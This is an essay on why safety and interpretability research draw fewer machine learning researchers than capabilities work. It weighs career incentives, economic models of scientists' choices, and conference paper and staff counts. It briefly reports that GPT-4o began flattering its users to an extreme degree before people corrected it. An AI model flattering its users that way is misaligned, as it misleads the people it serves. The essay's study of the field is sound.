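# Why safety and interpretability research attract fewer people than capabilities research in machine learning

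## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most researchers in the field try to make these systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply (capabilities research). A small but fast-growing share work on keeping the systems from doing harm (safety) or on finding out how they work internally (interpretability). People who remark on the imbalance usually give one of three reasons: safety work does not suit the people the field attracts, interpretability papers collect fewer citations, and those who do safety or interpretability work get less credit. Testing any of these explanations depends on how one divides research into these categories, and people divide it differently.

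### Three kinds of research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. One example is the work on how language models keep track of word order. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, needs an added signal for each word's position in a text, and early versions gave every position its own fixed label. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recounts how researchers identified the limits of that scheme and devised others that scale better. The newer schemes helped give current models their very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

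Safety research is technical work whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. In a well-known example, a few small stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. Safety researchers look for such failures and for ways to build models that withstand them. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, classify this work as robustness research. Their other two areas are interpretability and reward learning, in which a system has to learn what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. They also call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", which is fair. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making systems pursue what their designers intend.

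Interpretability research explains what happens inside a trained model or why it gives a particular output. This is difficult because training produces the model's inner workings as billions of numbers, and nobody writes them by hand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes one of the company's projects in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the steps to its answer. A feature (a pattern of activity that stands for a concept) for "Dallas" activated a feature for "Texas", which together with "capital" activated "Austin". The researchers call such a chain of connected features a circuit. This is mechanistic interpretability, which, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), aims to understand the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's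 capabilities. Others who call themselves interpretability researchers ask looser questions, such as which parts of a picture most affected a classifier's output, or whether an explanation helps a user predict what the model will do.

Interpretability only partly belongs to safety research. Many people hope that it will let engineers check a model for dangerous tendencies before release, and Amodei's essay largely defends that hope. Potts shares it for the long run but thinks that the safety gains so far have come mostly from other work. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and standing instructions, without analysing its internal circuits.

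Interpretability research is even harder to separate from capabilities research, because a tool for understanding a model can also help improve it. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for seeing what the inner layers of an image-recognition network respond to. In the two groups of interpretability papers that Toner and Acharya identified, the paper describing this method had more than twice as many citations as any other. But Potts points out that Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to find a classifier that set the state of the art on ImageNet, then a standard test of image recognition. The most cited paper in those groups was therefore also a capabilities paper, and anyone who compares citations between the two kinds of research has to decide where to count it.

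People disagree about how often this happens. Chris Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic, said in a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that the field had no very compelling examples yet of interpretability making models better. In some ways he liked this, since it kept his own work on the side of safety. Four years later, Potts gave a list of examples, including the discovery of induction heads, components of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. That discovery led to better versions of a rival design, the state space model. Olah and Potts disagree partly because they define interpretability differently. Olah was talking about taking networks apart piece by piece, while Potts counts even the work on word order as "guided by interpretability in a broad sense". Under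 the broad definition, a good deal of capabilities research already counts as interpretability, so the shortage of people is smaller.

### What a career in machine learning rewards

Academic credit in machine learning comes mostly from papers, especially those accepted at the main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. (Language researchers also have ACL and EMNLP.) *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how this affects interpretability. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who replied that it described his views pretty accurately. According to the post, a conference paper's success depends on whether it sets a new record on a benchmark, a shared test with a numerical score, or, more rarely, on whether it proves a theoretical result. Hubinger writes that this "decides who gets hired, promoted, and tenured in machine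 learning."

Citations come after acceptance. Researchers cite the work they use or argue with, and hiring committees treat the totals as a rough sign of influence. A few papers or people also win awards. Acceptances, citations and awards all affect who gets jobs at universities and at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pay at a company also depends on what the company wants built, so a researcher there can do well with few publications. An accepted paper helps a researcher get a post, and a post with money and computing power helps them write the next paper, so a small early handicap may grow.

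If Hubinger's description holds, an interpretability paper starts at a disadvantage, since a finding about how a model works can't be ranked on a leaderboard. Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, to address this problem, as an "adapter" between the usual way of judging research and the kind of research he wanted to see more of. Hubinger's description is seven years old, though, and it was sweeping even then. ACL and EMNLP have had a track for interpretability and analysis papers since 2020.

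### The explanations at their strongest

The argument from motives is roughly that machine learning advanced by trial and error on benchmarks, so it drew people who enjoy raising scores, and they concluded from their success that understanding could wait. Many cite the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that scaling up simple systems beats building in human knowledge. Someone who accepts it has a reason beyond taste to leave interpretability alone, because a year spent explaining the current model could have gone into building a better one. Potts often meets this attitude, which he labels "analysis is overrated". A colleague Olah respected told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit", though Olah thinks the typical view is milder. He also found that machine learning researchers expect summary statistics and line plots, and were surprised by his pictures of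 what single neurons respond to.

For safety research more broadly, the misfit has another source. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviewees' views on what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. An engineer who came to the field to build things might well keep away from a movement with that reputation.

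Most of this testimony is about the tastes of people already in the field, which may not be the reasons they entered it. Some of the same witnesses even expect interpretability to attract people. Hubinger reports Olah's argument that the work needs less computing power, still offers easy discoveries, and is close to the traditional scientific virtues, which many people find motivating. Amodei likewise says that it has "the flavor of basic science". A student from physics or neuroscience may find that interpretability suits them better than chasing benchmarks.

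According to the citation argument, an interpretability researcher can do equally good work and still be cited less. A new architecture or dataset is cited each time somebody builds on it, while an account of how one particular model does one particular thing is useful to fewer people and may date once a better model comes along. This argument is an inference. Olah, Potts and Amodei all complain of doubters or neglect, but not of low citation counts. The closest published claim is a criticism that the study *From Insights to Actions* (2024) set out to test, that interpretability and analysis work lacks insights others can act on and therefore has little impact on language research. "Little impact" can easily become "few citations" when people repeat the criticism. Safety papers collect more citations on average, which counts against this explanation.

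Researchers complain explicitly that interpretability work gets too little recognition. Amodei writes that it "gets less attention than the constant deluge of model releases", although he thinks it is arguably more important. He adds in a footnote that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance in academia", and mentions reports that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on the subject "on seemingly pretextual grounds". Potts says that everyone in the field is used to reactions running "from skepticism to dismissal". Together with the conference system that Hubinger describes, these complaints make lack of recognition a serious explanation. On this account, ambitious people notice that a researcher who explains a model gets less standing than an equally good researcher who beats a record.

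The evidence for this complaint is thin. Amodei compares the field with product launches, which get more attention than nearly all research, including capabilities papers. The workshop is a single case that he reports second-hand, with the caveat "if true". Amodei and Potts also have a stake in the field. Amodei ends his appeal for more researchers by mentioning open posts on Anthropic's interpretability team, and Potts wrote his piece for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, had organised. They know the field far better than outsiders do, but people in most specialities think their own is undervalued. The work has also received some public recognition. TIME put Olah on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, though the recognition of one famous founder is weak evidence of how a second-year doctoral student fares.

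### Few willing people, or few places

If few people really do work in safety and interpretability, the reason could be that few researchers want to, or that there are too few posts, grants and supervisors for those who do. The three explanations all concern willingness. If they are right, employers should struggle to fill vacancies, and students should pass over safety projects on offer. If there are too few places, each post should attract many qualified applicants, and there should be people doing capabilities research who would rather work on safety or interpretability. Prizes and better treatment by reviewers would help if researchers were unwilling, but if every opening already had dozens of good applicants, they would only add more applicants.

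People who write on the subject tend not to separate a shortage of willing people from a shortage of places for them. Amodei asks for "many more" academics and independent researchers, which sounds like a shortage of willing people, but on the same page urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give interpretability more resources, which would create places. Potts wants to recruit "even more of my smartest colleagues", who presumably already have jobs and could switch if they wanted to. Hubinger comes closer to describing a shortage of places, writing that researchers who might like to change direction cannot do so unless the new direction can support a career. The two shortages can also reinforce each other, since a department that sees no prestige in a subject will not hire in it, and students who see no hiring will choose another.

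The number of research jobs also changes for reasons that have little to do with what researchers enjoy. Toner and Acharya found the European Union a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, with China much further behind than it was in robustness. They suggest that one reason may be the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. More recently, investors have funded interpretability work. Goodfire reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and a company of that value can pay for research jobs that universities never created.

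Whether interpretability seems to attract few people also depends on the comparison. The field is small compared with machine learning as a whole, and with neuroscience, whose community Olah in 2021 put at orders of magnitude larger than the one doing his kind of work. But it has grown quickly compared with other branches of language research. *From Insights to Actions* counted 90 papers in the interpretability and analysis track at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023. That is a rise of 77.8%, or about 21% a year, the fastest among the tracks that had existed since 2020. Growth rates tend to be higher when the starting number is small, and authors choose their own track, so some of the rise may be relabelling. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the subject puts people off.

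Within safety research, however, interpretability is popular. Mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that most excited the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, along with governance research and black box evaluations, which test a model from the outside. Some alignment researchers complain that mechanistic interpretability is too popular. They say newcomers choose it because its projects are well defined and its skills carry over to ordinary machine learning jobs, while too few people work on harder, vaguer problems.

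## Models of how researchers choose what to work on

All three explanations depend on assumptions about how researchers weigh pay, credit and interest. Economists and sociologists have studied these trade-offs for decades, mostly among biologists and physicists. They were studying other questions, and some of their models apply to machine learning only with an extra assumption, but the models do yield testable predictions.

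### The taste for science

Economists say that scientists have a taste for science if they will accept lower pay for work they prefer, which in most studies means work they can choose for themselves and publish. Evidence of this taste is a compensating differential, the extra money a job has to offer because it lacks something people want. If two firms offer a biologist the same job, but one forbids publishing and offers more pay, the difference is roughly her compensation for not being able to publish.

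Wages alone can hide scientists' taste for publishing, as Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) explains. A firm that lets its scientists publish can pay them less because they value the freedom. But it may also get early access to discoveries with commercial uses, and its scientists may then share in the profits. These two effects push pay in opposite directions, so equal wages would not prove that scientists don't care about publishing. Stern found that firms that restrict publishing do offer higher wages.

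In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. The answers varied widely. A significant share of the scientists cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Abler scientists wanted more money to give it up. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) put the choice to more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and again found that people differ, with some unwilling to give up publishing. For *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 doctoral students and found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources.

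None of these surveys asked about the choice of topic, so applying them to safety takes an extra step. Even if most machine learning researchers find safety work dull and would want a large premium to do it, safety employers may not have to pay that premium, because a small field can hire the people who like the work. Sauermann and Roach make the same point about secretive firms, which can keep results quiet cheaply by hiring scientists who don't care to publish. The typical researcher's tastes limit a field only once it has run out of people with different tastes, which considerably weakens the argument from motives. Every safety post could attract many applicants even if most people in machine learning would rather build things.

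Secretive firms face a disadvantage because the scientists who don't mind secrecy tend to be less able. If safety or interpretability papers were harder to publish, the field might fill its jobs but still lose the strongest candidates. People's reasons for wanting to publish would also matter. Sauermann and Roach suggest that someone who accepts low pay now to build a reputation may later ask for more or leave, while someone who values open science for its own sake has less reason to do so.

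### A benefit that everyone shares

A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, so each person has a reason to let others contribute. Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a clear case. A researcher who helps to prevent one is no safer than a neighbour who did nothing, but only the researcher gives up a better-paid job to do it.

A forum essay of 2023 puts numbers on this. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. (Someone who would pay $650 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values a statistical life at $6.5 million.) Published estimates run from about $5 million to $8 million, and the essay takes the middle. It then imagines a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that his or her own work would cut that risk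 by 5%. What the work is worth to the researcher, counting only his or her own survival, is

5% × 5% × $6.5 million = $16,250.

The essay estimates the cost by comparing a graduate student's stipend of $35,000 with a software engineer's salary of $123,000, a cautious figure from the lower end of the range. The difference is $88,000 a year, or $440,000 over five years. On these figures, a purely selfish researcher would give up about 27 times as much as they got back.

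The estimated benefit of $16,250 is probably too high. It assumes that the researcher's work has a 5% chance of lowering the risk from 20% to 15%. That is an average reduction of a quarter of a percentage point per researcher, so if such contributions added up, eighty researchers would remove the whole risk. Few people in the field would claim to contribute that much. If "cut by 5%" instead means cutting the 20% risk by a twentieth, to 19%, the benefit falls to $3,250. The essay multiplies $16,250 by five because AI researchers earn more than most people and may pay more for safety, but the resulting $81,250 is still far below the cost.

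The cost estimate has a worse problem, because $440,000 is the cost of going to graduate school. A doctoral student who works on capabilities also lives on a stipend and also turned down the software job. Measuring the cost of choosing safety would require comparing safety and capabilities work at the same career stage. The essay does suggest $90,000 for independent alignment work against $250,000 for capabilities work, but only as an illustration, and the two jobs differ in type of employer as well as topic. Its author looked for salaries in the two kinds of research, found none, and acknowledged that the whole argument might depend on this point. If a laboratory pays both groups the same, choosing safety costs nothing, and even $3,250 would be enough to favor it.

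The essay also accounts for altruism by supposing that a researcher cares about 150 other people, each a tenth as much as about himself or herself. That adds the equivalent of fifteen lives, worth $243,750, and the fivefold adjustment for income brings the total to more than $1.2 million, well above the cost. For a researcher who valued all eight billion people equally, the total would be $400 trillion (the essay uses a higher value per life there). The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much the researcher cares about strangers and whether he or she believes in the risk. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible sees no need for the work, and so isn't leaving it to others.

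The public-good argument cannot by itself explain why researchers prefer capabilities, because most published research is a public good. Anyone may use a new architecture once the paper is out, and its inventors can't charge for it, yet people still invent architectures. Scientists have long had a private reward for public work in the form of credit, which Merton calls "the coin of recognition" in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). The argument therefore needs the further claim that safety work earns less credit or less money for the same effort.

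Companies probably have a commercial incentive to favour capabilities research over safety research. Better capabilities bring in customers, while a company that spends heavily on preventing a widespread disaster protects its rivals as much as itself and may fall behind them. However, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is an alignment technique that also made chatbots good enough to sell. This suggests that companies will fund safety work of this kind and neglect work that customers don't notice.

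Credit is a flawed substitute for pay because colleagues give it for work that looks useful, which may not be the work that reduces the risk. The border between safety and capabilities is so vague that a researcher who wants a safety reputation and a capabilities salary can do capabilities work and sincerely call it safety. Counts that rely on researchers' own labels would then overstate the amount of safety research.

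### The Matthew effect

Merton, a sociologist, drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who told her repeatedly that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. The effect appeared mainly when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. One laureate described a man who had an idea first but could find nobody to run the experiment. Others later ran it and won the prize, and "he's a footnote." Because recognition also brings better facilities, an early lead can grow even if everyone judges each paper fairly.

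The laureates were describing an advantage they enjoyed themselves, which makes them fairly credible, but they could not measure it. Famous scientists may also write better papers, and *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) separates the effect of status from that of quality. It studies scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious award in biomedicine, and looks only at papers they published beforehand, which the award could not have improved. Each paper was paired with a very similar one, with the same citation trend up to then, by a scientist who had narrowly missed the award. Citations to the winners' papers rose after the award, but the effect was small and soon faded. It was larger for papers in novel areas, papers that combined several fields and papers in less cited journals, where readers had the least other evidence of quality. Winners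 who had been less well known beforehand also gained more.

The effect is much larger for funding. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants with nearly identical review scores who fell just above or below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, partly because some of the losers stopped applying. The Research on Research Institute in London has since tested the pattern elsewhere, and its *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that it holds across several funders and countries. *Early-career setback and future career impact* describes the opposite possibility, that failure drives out the less determined, so those who stay after a setback do better than expected.

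All of this is about people, and applying it to topics requires an assumption. The most likely link is supervisors. Doctoral students mostly work on whatever their supervisor has grants for, so a subject with few established professors trains few students and therefore produces few new professors. Merton adds that people are more likely to read a paper if its author is famous, which matters because, by one estimate he cites, a chemist reads only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Safety and interpretability are young fields that draw on several disciplines, and Azoulay and colleagues found that a famous name helps most in such fields. A shortage of famous researchers should therefore hurt them more than it would hurt an older field. By the same reasoning, a few eminent converts could help these fields a lot, and a young researcher may find it easier to become well known in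 a field that has fewer well-known people.

The Matthew effect can't explain how the imbalance began, since it only enlarges a difference that already exists. Any prize with a fixed number of places also passes over good work. Merton points out that the French Academy had only forty seats, so it always left out someone who deserved one, and that Descartes and Proust were among those it never admitted. A small field could easily go several years without a prize even if the judges had nothing against it.

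### Scores and curiosity

Two arguments specific to machine learning try to explain the original difference, and the first is that progress is easier to measure in capabilities than in safety. A researcher who claims to have improved a model's capabilities can run it on a benchmark, and everyone can see the score. Scores let people compare quite different methods and detect small improvements that others can build on. Success in safety is harder to define. A model that has caused no harm so far may be safe, or may not yet have been in a situation where it would fail, and nobody can specify exactly what goals an aligned system should have. Judging safety work often requires people to read and rate a model's output, which is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. Credit for safety work is therefore likely to depend more on opinion than credit for capabilities work, which can follow achievement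 fairly closely.

This argument applies to only some safety research. Robustness researchers, for example, can measure how often a doctored image fools a classifier, and they have made slow but visible progress on that measure. Credit for capabilities papers is also less predictable than the argument implies. In 2014 the conference now called NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same tenth of its submissions, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. A benchmark result evidently doesn't settle how reviewers will judge a paper. If measurement is the obstacle, safety researchers can partly remove it by building better tests.

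Two safety researchers argued in 2022 that people in machine learning are often motivated more by what is interesting than by what is useful. They said research attracts people who look for novelty and avoid work that seems boring, even if it matters more in practice. They thought this bias was strongest in areas without firm measures of success, where a paper can please reviewers without being very useful. They gave no data for this argument.

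Curiosity fails to explain why people avoid interpretability. How a network adds numbers or recognises a face interests many of the same people who find capabilities research interesting, and the low computing costs that Olah mentioned should appeal to academics, who can compete on ideas more easily than on hardware. If curiosity governs the choice, researchers should instead neglect the dull part of safety, such as checking a model against a long list of possible failures.

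The two arguments also conflict over interpretability, which is interesting and hard to score. The argument from measurement implies that it has too few people, while the argument from curiosity implies that it may well have too many. Mechanistic interpretability is popular among newcomers to safety, which fits the argument from curiosity better. But its well-defined projects also attract people, which seems more like the argument from measurement applied within safety research.

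### What each model predicts

The table gives what one should expect to find if each model accounts for the shortage of people.

| Model | Citations | Awards | Surveys | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for science | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Most researchers would want extra pay to do safety work | Few good applicants at equal pay, or higher pay for safety posts |
| Public good | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Many researchers call safety important and work on something else | Few applicants where safety pays less, plenty where it pays the same |
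| Matthew effect | Fewer for equally good papers by little-known authors, with the gap closing as famous people join | Mostly to established people and their topics | Researchers fear that changing topic would harm their careers | Crowds at famous groups, few elsewhere |
| Measurability | More for safety papers that supply a benchmark than for those that don't | Fewer for work without a score | Complaints that nobody can tell good safety work from bad | Newcomers choose projects with clear measures of success |
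| Interest | Interpretability papers do about as well as capabilities papers | Interpretability wins its share | Curiosity ranks above usefulness | Many for interpretability, few for routine testing |

Citations can therefore be evidence against only some of these models. If safety papers are well cited, that would weaken the arguments from measurability and the Matthew effect but would not affect the public-good argument. Selection bias (the distortion that arises when the papers one can study differ from those one can't) would limit even this evidence. If only unusually able or determined people enter an unrewarding field, their papers may be cited more than average because of who wrote them.

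Data on job applications can test several of the models at once. If safety posts attract more qualified candidates than they can take, at pay comparable with what those candidates could earn in capabilities research, then neither the taste for science nor the public-good argument is likely to be the main cause of the shortage. A large number of applications to a famous laboratory would mostly reflect its fame, as the Matthew effect predicts.

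Surveys are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to misread, because respondents can say that safety matters without giving anything up. The public-good argument depends on a gap between stated preference (what people say they want) and revealed preference (what they choose when the choice involves a trade-off). A survey in which most researchers favour more safety work would support that argument only if those researchers had a real chance to do the work and turned it down.

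## Counts of papers and people

Testing these predictions requires knowing how big the gap is and whether it is closing. Papers are easier to count than people. In 2026 researchers classified all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. They put 2,328 (4.2%) under AI safety.

### Papers at the main conferences

The group used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to place each paper, based on its title and abstract, in one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a mixed class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Each safety paper also received one of 17 topics and a score for how central safety was to it.

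| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years, but there were only nine papers at the start, so classifying a few borderline cases differently would change that figure a lot. The figures for later years are more reliable. The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024 and has since risen by about two percentage points a year.

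The conferences also grew more than fourfold. They accepted 990 more safety papers in 2026 than in 2019, and 8,288 more papers on other topics. Safety's share of papers is therefore growing, but so is the gap in absolute numbers. The other papers include work on fairness and reliability, so not all of them are capabilities research.

Interpretability is the largest safety topic. Its 657 papers make up 28% of the safety papers but only 1.2% of all accepted papers. The next largest topics are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness led until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The counts show that reviewers at the main conferences do accept interpretability papers, which weakens the idea that a review system built around benchmark scores keeps the subject out. But the counts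 cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers reject interpretability papers more often than others.

The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a paper could count as safety research because of how its authors presented it. The group published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so others can check the decisions, but it did not report an error rate.

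### A second count

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classifies 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: the three main machine learning conferences, the large general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The study's purpose was to show that safety research ignores harm to Black people (none of the safety abstracts names Black communities), but it also gives yearly totals. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

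For 2025 the two counts are close, at 6.1% and 6.4%. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both relied on DeepSeek models and used nearly the same four classes of papers, so they may well share mistakes.

Silva did test the labels by having Gemma, a model from another family, repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research in 98% of cases. One author then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On the decision to keep or drop a paper, this reader sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and all 18 were papers that DeepSeek had kept and the reader would have dropped. The first pass therefore tends to count too many papers, as Silva intended, because a second pass would remove the doubtful ones.

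In the second pass, the model classified each paper by whether safety was a main goal or a side note. It rejected 990 of the 3,172 papers that had first passed as safety research, or 31%. The two models agreed less well on this question, and only moderately after Silva corrected for chance, although the human reader sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 disagreements. Removing the rejected papers lowers the share of safety papers in every year, but it still rises over time.

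The counts disagree about the early years. In the first count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, while Silva found that more than half the safety papers of 2020 were about understanding models. The samples are tiny, but much of the difference probably comes from how Silva classifies attacks on narrow systems such as image classifiers. Silva counts these as reliability research, and only attacks on language models and AI agents as safety research. This excludes a paper about stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign, which Toner and Acharya treated as a standard example of safety research.

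### How definitions change the share

*Rethinking AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, uses the history of community campaigns for road and driver safety to argue about what AI safety should include. Silva classified it as ethics rather than safety. Silva reserved the safety class for work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, because AI companies use roughly that definition when they decide which risks require them to act. Someone who defines safety as protecting people from harm by AI would count the paper as safety research.

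Although one paper hardly affects the total, applying the same rule to every ethics paper changes it substantially. Adding all of Silva's ethics papers to the safety papers gives 352 of 6,946 papers in 2020 (5.1%) and 2,495 of 20,160 in 2025 (12.4%). The 2025 share is nearly double the share under the narrow definition, but it has grown less than 2.5-fold since 2020, compared with about 13-fold under the narrow definition, because ethics research was already well established in 2020.

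Silva also compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness, the measurement of uncertainty and similar work as safety. Of 1,882 papers that they had labelled safety, Silva's first pass classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which covers far more than the conferences, estimates that safety makes up about 2% of AI research.

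The highest figures come from a broad definition applied to a narrower set of papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched these papers for words such as "bias", "privacy", "testing" and "alignment", and had a language model decide which of the matches concerned safety and reliability. Their definition covers a product's whole life, including its effects after release.

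They split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 438 of 3,578 university papers (12%) and 255 of 1,527 company papers (17%) dealt with safety or reliability. (The totals printed in the paper, 3,140 and 1,272, leave out the safety and reliability papers.) Universities therefore devoted a smaller share of their published generative AI research to these topics than companies did.

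Strauss and colleagues also looked for papers on risky uses and effects of AI products, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers mentioned any of these. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. This partly fits the argument that researchers follow their curiosity and neglect the duller parts of safety. But researchers may lack data more than interest. Companies keep the records of how people use their products and have commercial reasons not to publicise problems, so outsiders can't easily study what happens after release.

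### Who writes the new safety papers

The group behind the first count searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. A tie could be an author's employer or a line in the acknowledgements. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the group could retrieve (16%) had one. The organisations and funders on the list support more papers every year, but most of the growth now comes from researchers with no visible tie to them.

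The figure of 150 is a minimum, because the group searched only for names on its list and estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations. The list was also broad in places, since it included Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal whose members work on many topics besides safety. Even if the true number were twice as high, more than two thirds of the 2026 papers would have come from outside.

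A few organisations on the list account for much of the output. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers over the whole period, and Google DeepMind led 42 and had an author on 107. The foundation Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most often acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. A paper without such a link probably had ordinary university or company funding.

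Hundreds of safety papers a year now come from researchers with no apparent connection to the organisations that exist to promote safety work. This counts against the argument from motives. If safety work repelled the sort of people who go into machine learning, it should have stayed mostly with those organisations.

It is less clear whether these researchers took up safety for its own sake. Silva found that work on attacking, defending and restraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as companies released chatbots to the public. This work has commercial value because a chatbot is harder to sell if anyone can prompt it to misbehave. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, fell from 18% of safety papers to under 1%. The number of papers on the topic stayed roughly level, at about six in 2020 and eight in 2025, but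 almost none of the newcomers chose it. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers describe no harm.

The growth therefore fits the public-good argument fairly well, because researchers moved into the parts of safety that bring private rewards. It also fits a simpler explanation, that researchers study whatever technology is new, which after 2022 meant chatbots and their faults. Some of the increase may also come from authors beginning to call familiar work safety research. Paper counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

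### How many people work on safety

Estimates of the number of people are much rougher. In 2025 one analyst listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and used their websites, LinkedIn and published work to estimate how many full-time staff each had. The 67 organisations still active had about 600 in total, compared with an estimated 300 in the whole field in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Interpretability was among the three largest technical categories.

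The analyst described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess, and readers found problems. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The analyst estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Another reader noticed that each new edition of the estimate raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people.

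The analyst's estimate of 21% annual growth is also doubtful. It is based on the assumption that every organisation had its present number of staff from the day it was founded, which overstates early staff numbers and understates growth. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives about 26% a year, but part of that growth comes from organisations newly added to the analyst's list.

Even so, staff numbers have grown far more slowly than papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical safety staff doubled, while safety papers at the three main conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Higher productivity at safety organisations is unlikely to account for this gap. The search for affiliations suggests that most of the new papers come from students, professors and company researchers who would never appear in a list of safety organisations, which would explain the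 difference.

The best figure for mechanistic interpretability alone comes from Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people". Five years earlier there had been only a handful. Nanda knows many of these people, but he was speaking casually and didn't say whether he was including students and part-time researchers.

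The newest headcount covers only frontier laboratories. In early 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety, and they declined to say. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees.

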